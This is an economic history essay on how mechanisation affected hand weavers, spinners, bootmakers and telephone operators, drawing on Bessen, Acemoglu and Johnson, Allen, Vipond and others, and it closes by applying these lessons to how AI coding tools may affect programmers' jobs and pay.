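If a loom doubles output per worker (A) and the price elasticity of demand (ε) is 1.5, the quantity of cloth sold rises to 2.83 times its old level, so the industry needs 41% more workers. If ε is 0.5, the quantity sold rises by only 41% and the industry needs 29% fewer workers. If ε is exactly 1, the quantity sold doubles and the number of jobs stays the same. A larger improvement has a larger effect in the same direction. If A rises fourfold, jobs double when ε is 1.5 and halve when it is 0.5. Rapid progress is therefore no more likely than slow progress to destroy jobs.

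The formula assumes that firms pass their savings on to buyers. If they keep the price the same, sales don't grow and doubling A halves the jobs. It also assumes that the industry's labour is its only cost, but in weaving, yarn made up nearly two thirds of the price of a piece in the boom. If a machine had halved every cost except yarn, the price would have fallen by only 18%. Sales would still have had to double to save every weaving job, which takes an elasticity of about 3.4. Better weaving machines were therefore much more likely to eliminate weavers' jobs than the growing demand for cloth suggests.

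### Why textile jobs rose and then fell

Bessen (2019) argues in *Automation and Jobs* that jobs in textiles, steel and car-making grew along with productivity for decades, and fell only once people had most of the cloth, steel and cars they wanted. In the American cotton textile industry, output per hour rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed many more workers. American weaving mills still employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958, but only 16,000 by 2011.

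*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen 2019), a chapter based on the same research, gives rough estimates of the elasticity for cotton, 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. In the formula, doubling productivity would more than double jobs at the 1810 elasticity and cut them almost in half at the 1995 elasticity.

In his explanation, Bessen ranks the uses of cloth by how much each is worth to the buyer, who pays for every use worth more than the price. In the early 1800s, Bessen writes, the average adult had one set of clothing, so a lower price led many people to buy a second. By the mid-twentieth century most closets were full, and cheaper cloth went into curtains and upholstery.

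A simple version shows how this makes jobs rise and then fall. Suppose that the average use is worth 1, and that the share of uses worth more than a price p is e^(−p), one of several common patterns that Bessen considers. The elasticity then equals the price, so it falls as cloth gets cheaper. In each row below, productivity is twice as high as in the row above:

| Price | Share of uses that people buy cloth for | Jobs (highest = 100) |
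|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 20 |
| 2 | 14% | 74 |
| 1 | 37% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 82 |
| 0.25 | 78% | 53 |

Bessen's fitted version follows the actual demand for cloth, steel and cars very closely. This supports it less than it seems to, because series that rise together for a century or more usually fit each other well, and the pattern Bessen chose guarantees that the elasticity eventually falls. But we do need some explanation of this kind, because productivity grew at similar rates when textile jobs were multiplying and when they were disappearing, so its speed can't explain the difference.

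The model also assumes that workers and machines go on working together. If a machine takes over a job completely, extra demand brings no extra work for the people who did it. Bessen thinks such complete automation is rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, elevator operator was the only one that had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. Cotton hand weaving was a similar case, because the power loom needed someone to tend it but no one to weave by hand.

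### The cotton industry outgrew its weavers

Wood's counts, which Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce, give separate figures for the industry and the craft. The totals here add the two columns together:

| Year | Factory workers | Hand weavers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 60,000 | 108,000 | 168,000 |
| 1806 | 90,000 | 184,000 | 274,000 |
| 1820 | 126,000 | 240,000 | 366,000 |
| 1831 | 187,000 | 240,000 | 427,000 |
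| 1839 | 259,000 | 135,000 | 394,000 |
| 1847 | 277,000 | 53,000 | 330,000 |
| 1850 | 331,000 | 40,000 | 371,000 |
| 1862 | 452,000 | 3,000 | 455,000 |

Acemoglu and Johnson's text gives 336,000 for 1820, which must be a slip, because the parts add up to 366,000.

Cotton employment more than doubled between 1788 and 1820, and by 1862 it was higher than ever, with hardly any hand weavers left, but it fell in between. From 1831 to 1847 factories added 90,000 workers while the number of hand weavers fell by 187,000, so the industry lost nearly a quarter of its jobs. Part of that loss reflects bad trade in 1847, but employment in 1850 was still 56,000 below its 1831 level. The real loss was probably larger, since the early figures leave out perhaps 50,000 people who helped the hand weavers. New jobs therefore took more than twenty years to replace the old ones, even though the industry's sales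 were growing enormously.

Acemoglu and Johnson also say that power-loom weaving never employed anywhere near as many people as hand weaving at its peak. That was true while the hand weavers were losing their trade, but "never" is too strong, at least for 1860. In 1833 factories employed 75,000 people in weaving, less than a third of the 240,000 hand weavers of the 1820s. Wood doesn't separate factory weavers from spinners after 1833, but if weaving kept the same share of factory jobs, it employed about 163,000 people in 1862. An estimate based on the number of looms is higher. Guest's mill of 1823 needed 125 workers for 200 looms, and at that rate the 400,000 power looms of 1860 would have needed 250,000 workers, though by then weavers may have been minding more looms each.

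Between 1806 and 1820 the number of cotton workers rose by a third, but the industry's weekly wage bill fell by more than a quarter because average pay fell so far. On Acemoglu and Johnson's averages, which cover both kinds of worker, weekly pay dropped from 200d to 108d.

Much of the gain from cheaper cloth went to buyers, many of whom lived abroad. Cotton goods made up 6% of British exports by value in 1784–86 and 42% in 1814–16. British workers' gains as buyers were limited because clothes were a small part of their spending.

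### Did other workers gain?

The weavers' losses would fit the optimists' case if higher productivity had raised pay elsewhere. According to *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009), that took a long time. Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker in Britain rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described factory owners growing rich while their workers stayed poor.

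The 12% comes from the economic historian Charles Feinstein. After allowing for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of town life, Feinstein (1998), in *Pessimism Perpetuated*, found that the average working-class family's standard of living rose by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Others have found larger gains. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, compares several estimates for the same sixty years:

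| Estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's wages with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Feinstein's and Clark's estimates of real wages diverge after 1815, mostly because they use different prices. Their figures for money wages are nearly the same. From 1815 to 1851 real wages rose by 51% in Clark's estimate, 25% in Allen's and 21% in Feinstein's. In *Pessimism Preserved*, Allen combined what he thought were the best parts of the two rival price indices and got a result much closer to Feinstein's. To test the disputed weight for bread and flour, he worked out how much wheat the country would have eaten under each index. Clark's early weight implied less than the available supply and Feinstein's implied more, so Allen chose one in between. Clark later raised his weight but kept the same food prices, which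 Allen also disputes. Allen adds that real wages pause during the industrial revolution even with Clark's index, though less markedly.

Crafts accepts Allen's wage figures but disputes his conclusion. He estimates that output per worker rose by 39% between 1780 and 1840, which leaves a smaller gap between output and wages than Allen found. He also distinguishes what a wage buys from what it costs the employer. Suppose a mill still pays 10s a week after the price of cloth halves, while the price of bread stays the same. The worker can buy no more bread, but the mill must sell twice as much cloth to cover the wage. Workers' living standards can therefore lag behind output even if employers keep no larger share of what they sell.

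Measured as a cost to employers, British wages rose by 39.8% between 1770 and 1840, close to the 43.9% rise in output per worker, but their purchasing power rose by 27.1%. Crafts concludes that labour's share of national income hardly changed, at 61% in 1770 and 59% in 1840, whereas Allen estimates that it had fallen to 49% by 1840. In Crafts's figures, the share going to profits grew at the expense of landowners' rents. Part of the gain that workers missed went overseas, because British exports became so cheap that a given quantity of them bought about 44% fewer imports in 1840 than in 1801.

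National averages also hide large differences between counties. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020) point out in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* that money wages and prices in England both rose by about 50% between the 1760s and the 1830s, so average real wages barely changed. But money wages rose by 80% to 90% in the industrialising counties and by only 15% to 25% in the farming ones. If prices rose equally everywhere, real wages rose by 20% to 27% in the industrialising counties and fell by 17% to 23% in the farming ones.

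These are mainly farm labourers' wages, so they are weak evidence of pay inside the mills. They do show that hand weavers became poor in the same part of the country where labourers' wages were rising. Since the comparison covers seventy years, much of that rise may have come after 1820, too late to help weavers leave the trade in the worst years before then.

The hand weavers still fared badly. Crafts, who is the most sceptical about a general squeeze on labour, calls the effect of mechanisation on some workers "devastating" and the weavers the most notorious case. Their money wage was the same in 1830 as in 1770.

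### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, was at first optimistic about how machinery would affect workers. The first edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, in 1817, did not mention that machines might harm them. That year the economist John Barton wrote to him arguing that machinery could reduce the demand for labour, and Ricardo rejected the argument. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labor".

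In 1821 David Ricardo added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his *Principles* and said that his opinion of machinery had changed considerably. Its main example is a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on wages, gets back goods worth £15,000 and keeps £2,000 as profit. One year he sets half the workers to build a machine, so the year's work produces a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of goods. After taking his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left for wages. He is as rich as before, but can now employ fewer than half as many people.

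Ricardo did not conclude that governments should discourage machines. He thought that larger profits would lead to more saving and eventually more hiring, and that owners would take their capital abroad if they could not use machines at home. The historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues stress this hopeful side of the chapter.

Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers helped to change Ricardo's mind. He entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on its committee on poor relief. That August, cavalry broke up a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people, many of them weavers, who had gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. Acemoglu and Johnson's guess is reasonable, but they acknowledge that nobody has found a particular moment when he changed his view. If the weavers did persuade him, his conclusion was sound, but the weavers were a doubtful example, because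 most of the fall in their pay up to then had other causes.

### New tasks and the power to bargain

Acemoglu and Johnson, building on Ricardo, argue that what an employer is willing to pay depends on how much one more worker would add to output, which economists call the marginal productivity of labour. Marginal productivity can fall while output per worker rises. If ten people with hand tools make 100 yards of cloth and a machine with two tenders makes 200, output per worker has risen tenfold, but a third tender may add nothing.

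In Acemoglu and Johnson's account, automation raises pay only if it creates enough work elsewhere. Spinning machines had created such work in weaving. Workers stopped attacking spinning machinery after riots in 1779, and the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond attributed this to the jobs available in weaving. The power loom did not create similar work in spinning, which was already mechanised. Acemoglu and Johnson think that new tasks in railways, heavy industry, repair and office work began to fill this gap only in the 1830s, and did so widely only after about 1850.

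Their other condition is bargaining power, without which workers may get little even when they produce more. Before 1832 fewer than one man in ten could vote. Factory owners agreed not to hire people who had left another mill nearby, and the authorities did not stop them, though the law forbade workers to organize.

Hand weavers repeatedly tried and failed to get legally enforced minimum rates. In 1807 about 130,000 people signed a petition for a legal minimum rate for weaving, and the next year the Commons turned down a bill to create one. A parliamentary committee rejected the idea again in 1811, arguing that the law should leave people free to sell their labour. In 1812 weavers around Glasgow persuaded magistrates to approve a list of fair rates, but employers refused to pay them. The weavers went on strike for several weeks, and the courts imprisoned their leaders. In 1813 Parliament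 repealed the old law that had let magistrates set wages, and in 1835 it rejected another weavers' bill.

It is hard to know how much a minimum rate would have achieved. It would have stopped merchants from undercutting one another, which some merchants also wanted. But there were far too many weavers for the work, so some would have had none unless merchants shared out the orders. A higher price for hand-woven cloth would also have made slower power looms profitable, as it had in the boom.

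The dates of the laws against unions don't match the changes in weavers' pay. Parliament passed the Combination Acts in 1799 and 1800, and weavers' earnings peaked around 1805, while the ban was in force. Parliament repealed the acts in 1824 and restored some restrictions the next year, and pay collapsed again in 1826. Weavers did well under the ban while they were scarce, but legal unions didn't protect their pay once there were too many of them. The ban may have mattered more in the factories, where average pay hardly changed between 1806 and 1820 while the machines improved.

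### Who the Luddites were

Some workers turned to breaking machines. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot", and the phrase suits the first Luddites well. They were framework knitters in Nottinghamshire, who from 1811 sent threats in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. The stocking frames they smashed were hand-worked, a type more than two hundred years old. The knitters objected to how some employers used the frames: they made cheap stockings by cutting them out of a wide piece of fabric and sewing them up, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, and cut pay rates. The knitters often spared the frames of employers who paid properly.

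In Yorkshire, Luddites objected to the machines themselves. Croppers were well paid to finish woollen cloth by raising its surface and trimming it level with heavy hand shears. Gig mills did the raising and shearing frames did the trimming. In April 1812 croppers attacked Rawfolds Mill, where armed defenders drove them off, and later that month Luddites shot dead a mill owner, William Horsfall. Of the Luddites, croppers come closest to the case of skilled workers facing a machine that did their job.

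The Lancashire attacks were the closest to the weavers' case. In the same month, crowds attacked a power-loom mill at Middleton, where guards killed several people, and burned down another at Westhoughton. Food was very expensive that spring and hunger brought many people out, so the attacks were only partly about looms.

The government sent thousands of troops, and Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. In January 1813 the authorities in York hanged seventeen men. East Lancashire weavers broke power looms again in 1826, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830–32. Both groups had little to live on besides the work the machines replaced. Crafts cites research that ties the Swing riots to the spread of threshing machines, which had taken away the labourers' winter earnings.

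### What changed after 1850, and what it implies for AI

Acemoglu and Johnson credit the later rise in wages to new tasks and to a shift in power towards workers, as more men got the vote and unions grew. The dates fit new tasks better than the shift in power. In most estimates real wages were rising by the 1840s, but most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867, and unions had no secure legal standing until 1871. Workers' greater power can't have started the rise, though it may have kept it going.

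Organised bargaining came early to cotton. In 1853, power-loom weavers and employers in Blackburn agreed a standard list of piece rates. Such a list makes it harder for a single mill to cut its rates, as the Lawrence mill had done in 1842.

New tasks may also have appeared sooner than Acemoglu and Johnson suggest. Crafts reports that the lower middle class grew from 8.6% of all families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846, which he takes as a sign of many new kinds of work. Probably few hand weavers got those jobs.

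Allen explains the rise in wages without relying on new tasks or unions. In his model, new technology at first raises the demand for machines and buildings, which raises profits. Owners save and invest part of these profits, and after some decades there is enough capital for wages to grow in line with output. This is the best case for the view that higher productivity eventually raises wages. Real wages more than doubled between 1840 and 1900, so the view is right about workers in general over a century, but someone who started weaving at 15 in 1806 was already 49 in 1840.

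Acemoglu and Johnson infer from this history that nothing guarantees workers a share of what AI produces. They expect pay and conditions to suffer if firms use AI mainly to replace people and monitor those who remain. They expect workers to share the gains if AI gives them better information for solving problems and leads to new kinds of work, provided they have some bargaining power. They argue that firms and governments can choose between these directions.

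The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) repeats the argument more bluntly. It says the power loom spread throughout Britain between 1800 and 1820 and caused weavers' wages to collapse, but most of the fall came before the loom was in wide use. Weavers had bargaining power because they were scarce, not because they had unions or votes. Few American programmers belong to a union, and their high pay has also depended on scarcity. AI could reduce that scarcity even if demand for software grows fast enough to keep the industry hiring.

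## What happened in other mechanised crafts

Hand weaving was an easy trade to enter, the power loom kept improving, and weavers had few other jobs nearby. Other crafts were mechanised under different conditions, so comparing them helps to separate the usual effects of mechanisation from those peculiar to cotton weaving.

### Hand spinning

Before the factories, spinning probably employed more people in Britain than any other work except farming. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8% of the population, spun wool, flax or cotton around 1770. Nearly all of them were women and children working at home. *Stranded spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018) estimates that Britain would have needed a little over 500,000 full-time spinners in 1750. Most spinners worked part time, fitting the work around children and the harvest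 and doing more of it in winter, so more people depended on the income than this figure suggests.

Output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. Demand for yarn grew greatly as it became cheaper, but by nowhere near as much. Imports of raw cotton only about quadrupled between 1780 and the early 1790s. The formula linking jobs to price elasticity assumes that buyers respond at once, but in practice they take years. Humphries and Schneider put the job losses in the hundreds of thousands by the early nineteenth century.

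Nobody counted the unemployed, so Schneider collected more than 200 written sources that mention what work women could find. Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England and found work for women almost everywhere, with spinning in more than half of the places he described. Frederick Eden's survey of the poor in 1797 still found only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal. Conditions were much worse by the early 1830s, when a royal commission on the Poor Law (the system of parish relief) sent questions to the parishes. Of the 1,563 that replied, 34% reported little or irregular work for women and 14% reported none. Seasonal work was reported by 19%, including some of the parishes that reported little or irregular work.

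The places that appear in both Young's books and the replies to the commission all had work for women in Young's time, and more than 40% had spinning. By the 1830s none of them reported any spinning, and half had little or only irregular work for women.

These sources show that work became scarce, but they can't show how much of this was due to spinning machines. Humphries and Schneider point out that arable farms were also hiring fewer people. Still, a number of parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked, and the seasonal pattern fits that explanation, since women had spun most when the farms did not need them.

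The older view is that hand spinners soon found other work, above all in hand weaving. Some evidence from the time supports this. Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution* reports that machine spinning at Kendal seemed at first to hurt the hand spinners, but that the complaints did not continue. In 1791 the growing trade of the West Riding of Yorkshire employed every available worker. But the same history describes thousands of families in the rural South left "in great want" as machines spread and the industry moved to Yorkshire.

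Weaving could not have absorbed most of the spinners. By Allen's estimates, the number of cotton hand weavers grew by about 200,000 between 1780 and 1820. Even if every new weaver had been a former spinner, the new jobs would have employed less than a third of the 700,000 spinners. Many of the new weavers had been farm labourers or men from other textile trades, and most of the jobs were in or near Lancashire, while women had spun all over the country.

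The effect on a family therefore depended on what work its other members did. When machine-made yarn arrived, households lost their spinning work, but one like Radcliffe's, with a father at the loom, could earn more by weaving, while a farm labourer's household in the South gained nothing. A 2023 working paper on the same research, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*, also concludes that the effect on family incomes probably varied with the household and the jobs available locally.

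Few hand spinners could move to jobs in the mills. Factory pay in the 1790s was about twice what hand spinners had usually earned, but the early mills stood beside remote rivers, and their owners wanted women and children but had little work for the women's husbands. Many owners took orphans from the workhouses instead. By 1851, according to Schneider, the new spinning factories employed less than 1% of the population, and more than half of their workers were men and boys.

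Spinning fits the start of the power-loom pattern poorly, because there is little sign that spinners' pay boomed before the machines came, but it fits the later steps better. *The Industrial Revolution* reports that at Pucklechurch in Gloucestershire, machines were pushing out the less able spinners, and those who remained had to spin finer thread. They were paid a fixed sum per pound, so they did more work for the same money before the work disappeared.

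The damage also lasted longer than one working life. Most of the women who lacked work in the early 1830s had never been spinners, or had spun only as girls, but their mothers and grandmothers had relied on spinning. Schneider thinks the loss of spinning may have helped to push women out of paid work, and reports that their paid employment did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s.

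### Bootmaking

English bootmaking is a more hopeful case. About 220,000 people made boots in England in 1851, roughly one worker in thirty, and many of them knew the whole trade, from cutting the leather to finishing the boot. In 1855 organised workers kept out a sewing machine that could stitch boot leather, but it was in use in England by 1858. Workers with the new machinery could make more than four times as much as those using hand methods. Yet the industry still employed about 213,000 people in 1911, according to the economics newsletter Platypus Economics.

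The economic historian Hillary Vipond studied the changes hidden by that steady total. Census takers recorded occupations in words, and a single code for "bootmaker" would hide the differences between kinds of bootmaker. Vipond's doctoral thesis, *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2024), used machine learning to extract tasks from the original wording of about 180 million census entries between 1851 and 1911. An earlier report on the project with the same title (Vipond, 2020) gives the example of binders, who sewed the upper parts of boots together by hand. Nearly every county lost about 90% of its binders, while a new occupation, sewing machinist, appeared in the census.

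In all, 152,000 artisan jobs disappeared and 144,000 new ones were created. The old jobs had been spread across the whole country, and their number fell in every county. Nearly half of the new ones were in Northamptonshire and Leicestershire, so a binder in Cornwall who wanted to become a machinist would probably have had to move a long way.

Vipond also linked individuals from one census to the next and found that men who were already bootmakers rarely lost their place in the trade. The artisan jobs disappeared mainly because young men stopped entering them. She attributes this to the speed of adoption. When machines spread slowly, some customers still want the old skills, and workers who already have them can meet that demand until they retire.

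A rough calculation supports this. With 40-year working lives and no newcomers, retirement alone shrinks a trade by about 2.5% a year. Artisan bootmaking jobs fell by about two thirds in sixty years, or 1.8% a year, so the trade could have shrunk without pushing anyone out, provided the losses were spread fairly evenly. The number of cotton hand weavers fell much too fast for retirement to explain.

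The census did not record pay, so it is unclear whether the old bootmakers who kept their trade did well or earned much less than before. Hand weavers kept their occupation for many years while their earnings collapsed, and a census would have listed them as weavers throughout. The linked records also omit people who emigrated or died, and some of the emigrants may have left because work was short. Errors in the linking are less worrying, because a false match usually joins two people with different jobs and so exaggerates displacement.

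The result is also clearer for men than for women. Binders were mostly women, and their jobs disappeared quickly once the sewing machine arrived, so they probably fared worse than the male cordwainers, who made whole shoes. Vipond thinks the cordwainers lost out to a finer division of the work rather than any one machine.

It is also uncertain whether the young men were lucky to avoid a declining trade. The thesis describes them as choosing not to enter, but the abstract of a later paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*, describes opportunities that "vanish for new entrants". A census can show that a bootmaker's son became a clerk or a porter, but not whether he would have preferred to make boots.

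Growing sales kept the total number of jobs steady. If the workers in new jobs each made four times as many boots as an artisan, England was making about three times as many boots in 1911 as in 1851. The population roughly doubled in that time, so population growth accounted for much of the extra demand. With a constant population and the same rise in boots per person, the industry would have needed only about half as many workers.

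The sewing machine did not always reorganise a trade in this way. According to *Organizational Practices and Technology Adoption* (Kastis and Vipond, 2024), English tailors used the machines from the 1860s to work faster, but still made most clothes to order for individual customers. The trade reorganised only after Jewish tailors, fleeing pogroms in the Russian Empire from 1881, brought different working practices with them.

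### Telephone operators

In the early telephone network, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. The work grew faster than the number of customers, because 1,000 subscribers can make about 500,000 pairs and 10,000 can make about 50 million. By 1920 AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and about half of its staff were operators. Nearly all were young, white, American-born women. The company wanted women with a high-school education, a pleasant voice and quick hands, and it paid more than factories did.

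Automatic switching replaced most of this work. Customers dialled the number themselves, and equipment at the exchange connected the call. Inventors had built such systems in the 1890s, but AT&T found them no better than operators until the technology improved and the cost of manual switching rose. It had converted 32% of its telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last ones changed over in 1978.

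The national change therefore took almost sixty years, but in each place it was sudden. A company spent two or three years preparing, and then engineers cut the wires to the old switchboard and connected the new equipment within minutes. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, collected the dates of these switch-overs from company archives and old newspapers, and compared 261 smaller cities that switched by 1940 with more than 2,500 that had not. The number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50% to 80% immediately after a switch-over.

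To find out what happened to the women who lost their jobs, Feigenbaum and Gross had to follow them from one census to the next. Most women changed their names when they married, so the researchers linked the records using family trees that descendants had built on the genealogy site FamilySearch. They traced about 27,000 operators over ten years and compared each with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhood.

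In cities that kept manual exchanges, operators were about 25 percentage points more likely than these neighbours to be working as operators ten years later. A switch-over reduced that gap by about a third. Operators who had been over 25 were hit hardest, and were about 7 points less likely to be working at all than similar operators elsewhere. Women of all ages who still had jobs had moved more often into lower-paid occupations, and the typical pay of their occupations was about 5% lower.

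These figures probably understate the harm. They use the usual pay for an occupation rather than each woman's earnings, and a woman who spent two years out of work before finding a job looks unharmed ten years later. A government survey published in 1933 found that of 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities, 18 were back with the telephone company a year later and 33 had found work in other industries. Many of them had been unemployed in between and earned less afterwards.

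A company could not simply stop hiring before it automated an exchange, because the exchange needed its operators until the day of the switch-over. This limited how far turnover could reduce job losses, even though AT&T lost up to 40% of its operators in a year. At that rate, three years without hiring would have removed almost 80% of them if everyone had been equally likely to leave. The women who stayed longest were also those who had come to see the job as a career.

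Girls who grew up after the switch-over did better. They were as likely to be employed as girls in other cities, and they went mostly into secretarial jobs, which paid about the same, and restaurant work, which paid less. The youngest, aged 16 to 20, moved mostly into restaurants. Many of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before, so Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for young women once so many were available. In an earlier version of the study, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) also found that newspaper advertisements for these occupations increased after switch-overs, which suggests that demand grew.

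This good result is uncertain. Operator jobs made up a small share of all young women's work, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a fall in employment as large as the loss of those jobs, or a 10% rise or fall in wages. The recovery was also weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Depression, when fewer employers were looking for clerks.

### Which workers machines favoured

Spinners, bootmakers and operators each lost a particular job. Whether machines reduced the need for skill in general is a separate question, and the best evidence on it comes from nineteenth-century American factories.

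Between 1850 and 1910, skilled manual workers' share of American manufacturing jobs fell by 17 percentage points. Machine operatives and labourers gained only 7 of those points, and office workers, managers and other white-collar staff gained most of the rest. Katz and Margo (2014), in *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor*, call this hollowing out. A large factory that sold to distant markets needed many more people than an artisan's shop did to keep records, schedule work and manage staff. It also needed a few mechanics. One sewing-machine factory of the 1890s had three machinists in a workforce of 57 to make dies and maintain the equipment.

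In the whole economy, by contrast, the share of low-skilled jobs shrank, mainly because fewer people worked as farm labourers, while middle-skilled jobs held steady and high-skilled ones grew. So the country as a whole did not need less skill, even though artisans' work declined inside factories. Katz and Margo also found that white-collar pay rose modestly relative to other pay between 1820 and 1880, which means demand for those workers was growing faster than their numbers.

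In *De-skilling*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2023) looked more closely at why artisans lost ground. They used an 1899 American government study that recorded, step by step, how workers made hundreds of products, such as triangular saw files, by hand and by machine. For each of 4,405 matching steps, they compared the share of working time that semi-skilled and unskilled workers put in under the two methods. That share was higher under machine production in 36% of the steps.

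Powered machinery explained only 7% to 15% of this deskilling. The division of labour mattered more, because several people who each did one part of a job could replace an artisan who did all of it, with or without power. About half of the steps in the "machine" factories used no power.

The contrast is sharper than it would have been between typical firms, because officials compared the most modern factories they could find with the most old-fashioned hand methods, some of them decades out of date. The skill ratings are also based on job titles. A weaver with three power looms would probably have counted as semi-skilled, though she needed many months to become proficient.

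Machinery seems to have begun favouring educated workers around the end of the nineteenth century. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, in a 1998 paper summarised by Katz and Margo, trace the change to electric power and to continuous-process production, in which material flows through a plant with little handling. In steam-powered factories, skilled workers installed and repaired the machines, and many unskilled workers fed and tended them. Electricity eliminated much of the feeding and carrying. Most of the remaining jobs involved maintaining the equipment, which needed more training. Demand for skilled workers grew faster than demand for unskilled workers in every decade of the twentieth century, except possibly the 1940s.

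Whether a machine lowers the demand for skill depends on which part of the work it takes over and on how employers divide up the rest. The power loom automated the weaver's movements but still needed workers to tend it, and later machinery automated much of the tending.

### Four crafts compared

Here are the four crafts, from the slowest change to the fastest:

| Craft | Speed | Ease of entry | Demand compared with labour saved | Nearest new jobs |
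|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootmakers | Over about fifty years | Long to learn | Roughly kept up | Nearly half in two counties |
| Hand spinners | Cotton within about twenty years, wool and flax later | Very easy | Fell far behind | Distant mills and looms |
| Cotton hand weavers | Mostly within about twenty years | Easy for plain cloth | Fell behind for decades | Local mills, mostly hiring women and the young |
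| Telephone operators | Minutes in each city, sixty years nationally | A few entry requirements | More calls, but few needed operators | Offices and restaurants in the same city |

If AI coding tools spread the way boot machinery did, most working programmers would keep their jobs and the trade would close to newcomers. That outcome would require firms to keep needing the old skills for a long time. Platypus Economics reports that Vipond thinks a much faster change would make such a gentle adjustment far harder.

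Telephone switching is the better guide if an employer can replace a whole team at once. Existing staff lose their jobs whatever their experience, and the older ones find it hardest to recover. Newcomers can do reasonably well if other employers nearby want workers like them.

Hand spinning shows that slow mechanisation does not necessarily protect workers. Wool and flax spinning took decades to move into factories, yet many parishes were still short of work for women in the 1830s because the new jobs were few and far away. For programmers, distance may matter less than whether their skills match what new employers want. The weavers' case also suggests a risk to pay. If AI makes programming easy to take up, and people stay in it because they have no better work, earnings could fall a long way while the number of programmers hardly changes.

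Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, argue that the scale of a change should decide which precedent to use. They think that machines that replace human thinking, as the first factories replaced muscle and dexterity, would resemble the industrial revolution more than anything in the last fifty years. New jobs have outnumbered lost ones over the past two centuries, but many workers went through unemployment or lost the value of their skills. The argument about scale is a good reason to take spinning seriously as a precedent, though it depends on AI doing most of what its makers expect. Automatic telephone switching replaced operators about as completely as any technology has replaced an occupation, but operators were a small part of the American economy, so other industries could hire the young women who would have taken those jobs.

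Bootmaking and telephone operating both closed to most newcomers, so a fall in the employment of young programmers would not show which of these crafts programming more closely resembles. Most experienced bootmakers stayed in their trade, but many of the older operators had stopped working within ten years. What happens to programmers in their forties should therefore be a better guide to the resemblance than what happens to graduates.

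## What AI coding tools do to the value of programming skill

A programmer's pay depends partly on how many other people could do the same job, and AI changes that number when it takes over some of the job's tasks. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) offer a rule for predicting whether pay will rise or fall. If a machine takes over the easier tasks, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. Pay falls when the machine takes over the hardest tasks, because more people qualify, and this can happen even if the number of jobs grows.

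Accounting clerks are again their example of rising pay. They compare them with stock and inventory clerks, whose work looked just as easy to computerise in 1980. Computers took over the harder parts of it, such as working out prices and checking stock against specifications, and left people to count, weigh and shelve things. Hourly pay in this table allows for inflation:

| American workers | Number in 1980 | Number in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
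|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

### How the rule works

The rule assumes that anyone who can do a hard task can also do the easier ones, and that each worker in an occupation has to do every task in it that machines have not taken over. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation.

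Suppose tasks are rated by difficulty from 0, which anyone can do, to 1, and workers' expertise is spread evenly over the same range. If an occupation's hardest task is at 0.8, a fifth of workers can do the job. When a machine can do every task up to 0.5, the same fifth still qualify, and they earn more because the machine makes them more productive. When the machine reaches 0.8, anyone can do the tasks that are left, so newcomers arrive and pay falls to the level of jobs that need no training.

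In this version of the model, automation moves from easy tasks to hard ones, so the same technology can raise an occupation's pay for years and then cut it sharply. A rise in programmers' pay while AI does the simpler coding will not show that their pay is safe.

Autor and Thompson tested the rule by comparing official descriptions of American jobs from 1977 and 2018 to identify which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They graded each task's difficulty by how rare and specialised the words describing it were. Across 303 occupations, pay relative to other jobs rose where easy tasks had disappeared or hard ones had been added, and fell where the reverse had happened. Employment moved in the opposite direction, as the rule predicts.

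The word measure predicts which occupations pay well, but it could miss hard tasks that people describe in plain words, such as "decide what to build". Autor and Thompson also acknowledge another explanation for the accounting clerks. Their model assumes that demand for an occupation's work grows a lot when the work gets cheaper, but firms may already have had all the bookkeeping they wanted.

### Which of a programmer's tasks are hard

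For a junior programmer who works from a detailed description, writing the code is the hardest part of the job. If AI does it, that programmer is in the position of the inventory clerk. A senior programmer who also designs the system and is responsible for its failures is closer to the accounting clerk, because coding was one of the easier parts of the job.

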